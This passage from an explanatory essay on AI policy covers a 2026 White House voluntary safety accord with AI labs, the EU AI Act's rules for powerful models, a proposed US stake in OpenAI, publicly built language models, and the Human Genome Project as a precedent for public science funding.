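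The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the most recent test of whether visible danger leads to regulation. Trump brought the companies together after what *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed a one-page document calling for "four layers of controls and auditing". *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the commitments as voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding". He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

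The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to the ones reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

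The accord contains real commitments with dates, which is more than any government obtained between 2014 and 2018. Sunak told the New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Under the accord, outside auditors will check the companies' work, but the companies will hire and pay them, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. Amodei called the accord only "a start", and it leaves room for future laws.

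The European Union is the main counterexample to this reliance on goodwill. The Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, mainly to control particular uses of AI such as hiring and policing. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and since August 2025 developers of the most powerful models have had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The official code of practice for these duties covers loss of control. So a public body can write binding rules for frontier labs without building a model itself. EU officials were already drafting an AI law when ChatGPT appeared and could add to it, an advantage that Altman and Musk lacked in 2015.

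A government stake in OpenAI would be a different kind of public role. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the United States 5% of the company, and Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI presented the idea as a way to share the gains from AI with the public and hoped other labs would do the same. Congress would probably have to approve the stake. The government took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, but it did so under a law written for the chip industry.

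At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking that September, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. It would still be a minority holding, like those of DeepMind's early investors, who could not keep that company independent. It would also give the government a financial reason to approve the models it reviews. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic thought the proposal was mainly a way to win favour with the administration. Altman wrote that week that labs develop the technology but "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules".

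### Have states built large models themselves?

A few public bodies have built large AI models, though none is known to have led the field. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the city and national governments support, announced WuDao 2.0. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. That ratio overstates the difference in scale, because WuDao used only some of its parameters at a time. Still, a publicly backed institute was working at close to the largest scale of the time. Several of its researchers went on to lead companies, including Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, and China's best-known models now come from companies.

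Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023. It was among the best openly available models at the time but weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. The institute trained it on Amazon's computers. In 2022 a large international group trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer, although the private company Hugging Face coordinated the work. In 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose data and methods are also public.

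These projects show that public institutions can build large language models. They had the engineers and enough computing power to get within a year or two of the leaders. Their sponsors mostly wanted national capability, support for local languages or open science, and none set out to build AGI so that a public body could control it. A secret military project could have gone further, but there is no good evidence of one.

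### What made the Human Genome Project possible

Governments have paid for ambitious science before anyone could show them a working result. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read all three billion letters of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost about $3 billion. In the mid-1980s, the available methods were much too slow, and many biologists thought the project would waste money that small laboratories needed.

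The Human Genome Project began with Charles DeLisi, who ran health research at the US Department of Energy. He had a reason to want it, because the department had studied the genetic effects of radiation since the atomic bombs. In 1986 he started moving a few million dollars from his existing budget into the project. A panel of scientists that included critics endorsed it in 1988 and recommended $200 million a year of new money, so that other biologists would not lose their grants. Congress could also understand what it was funding, because anyone could measure progress by counting the DNA letters sequenced.

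AGI had no such sponsor in 2015, and nobody could have told Congress how to measure progress or when the work would be finished. A safety institute or a reporting rule would have been easier to define, which may be why governments eventually chose those.

The genome project also had a private competitor, Celera. It started in 1998, eight years after the public project, and had nearly caught up by 2000, partly because the public scientists released new data within a day. A public AGI project in 2017 would also have started late, but it could have learned from the research that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI were still publishing. By the time the British institute opened in 2023, OpenAI had released GPT-4 without explaining how it was built.
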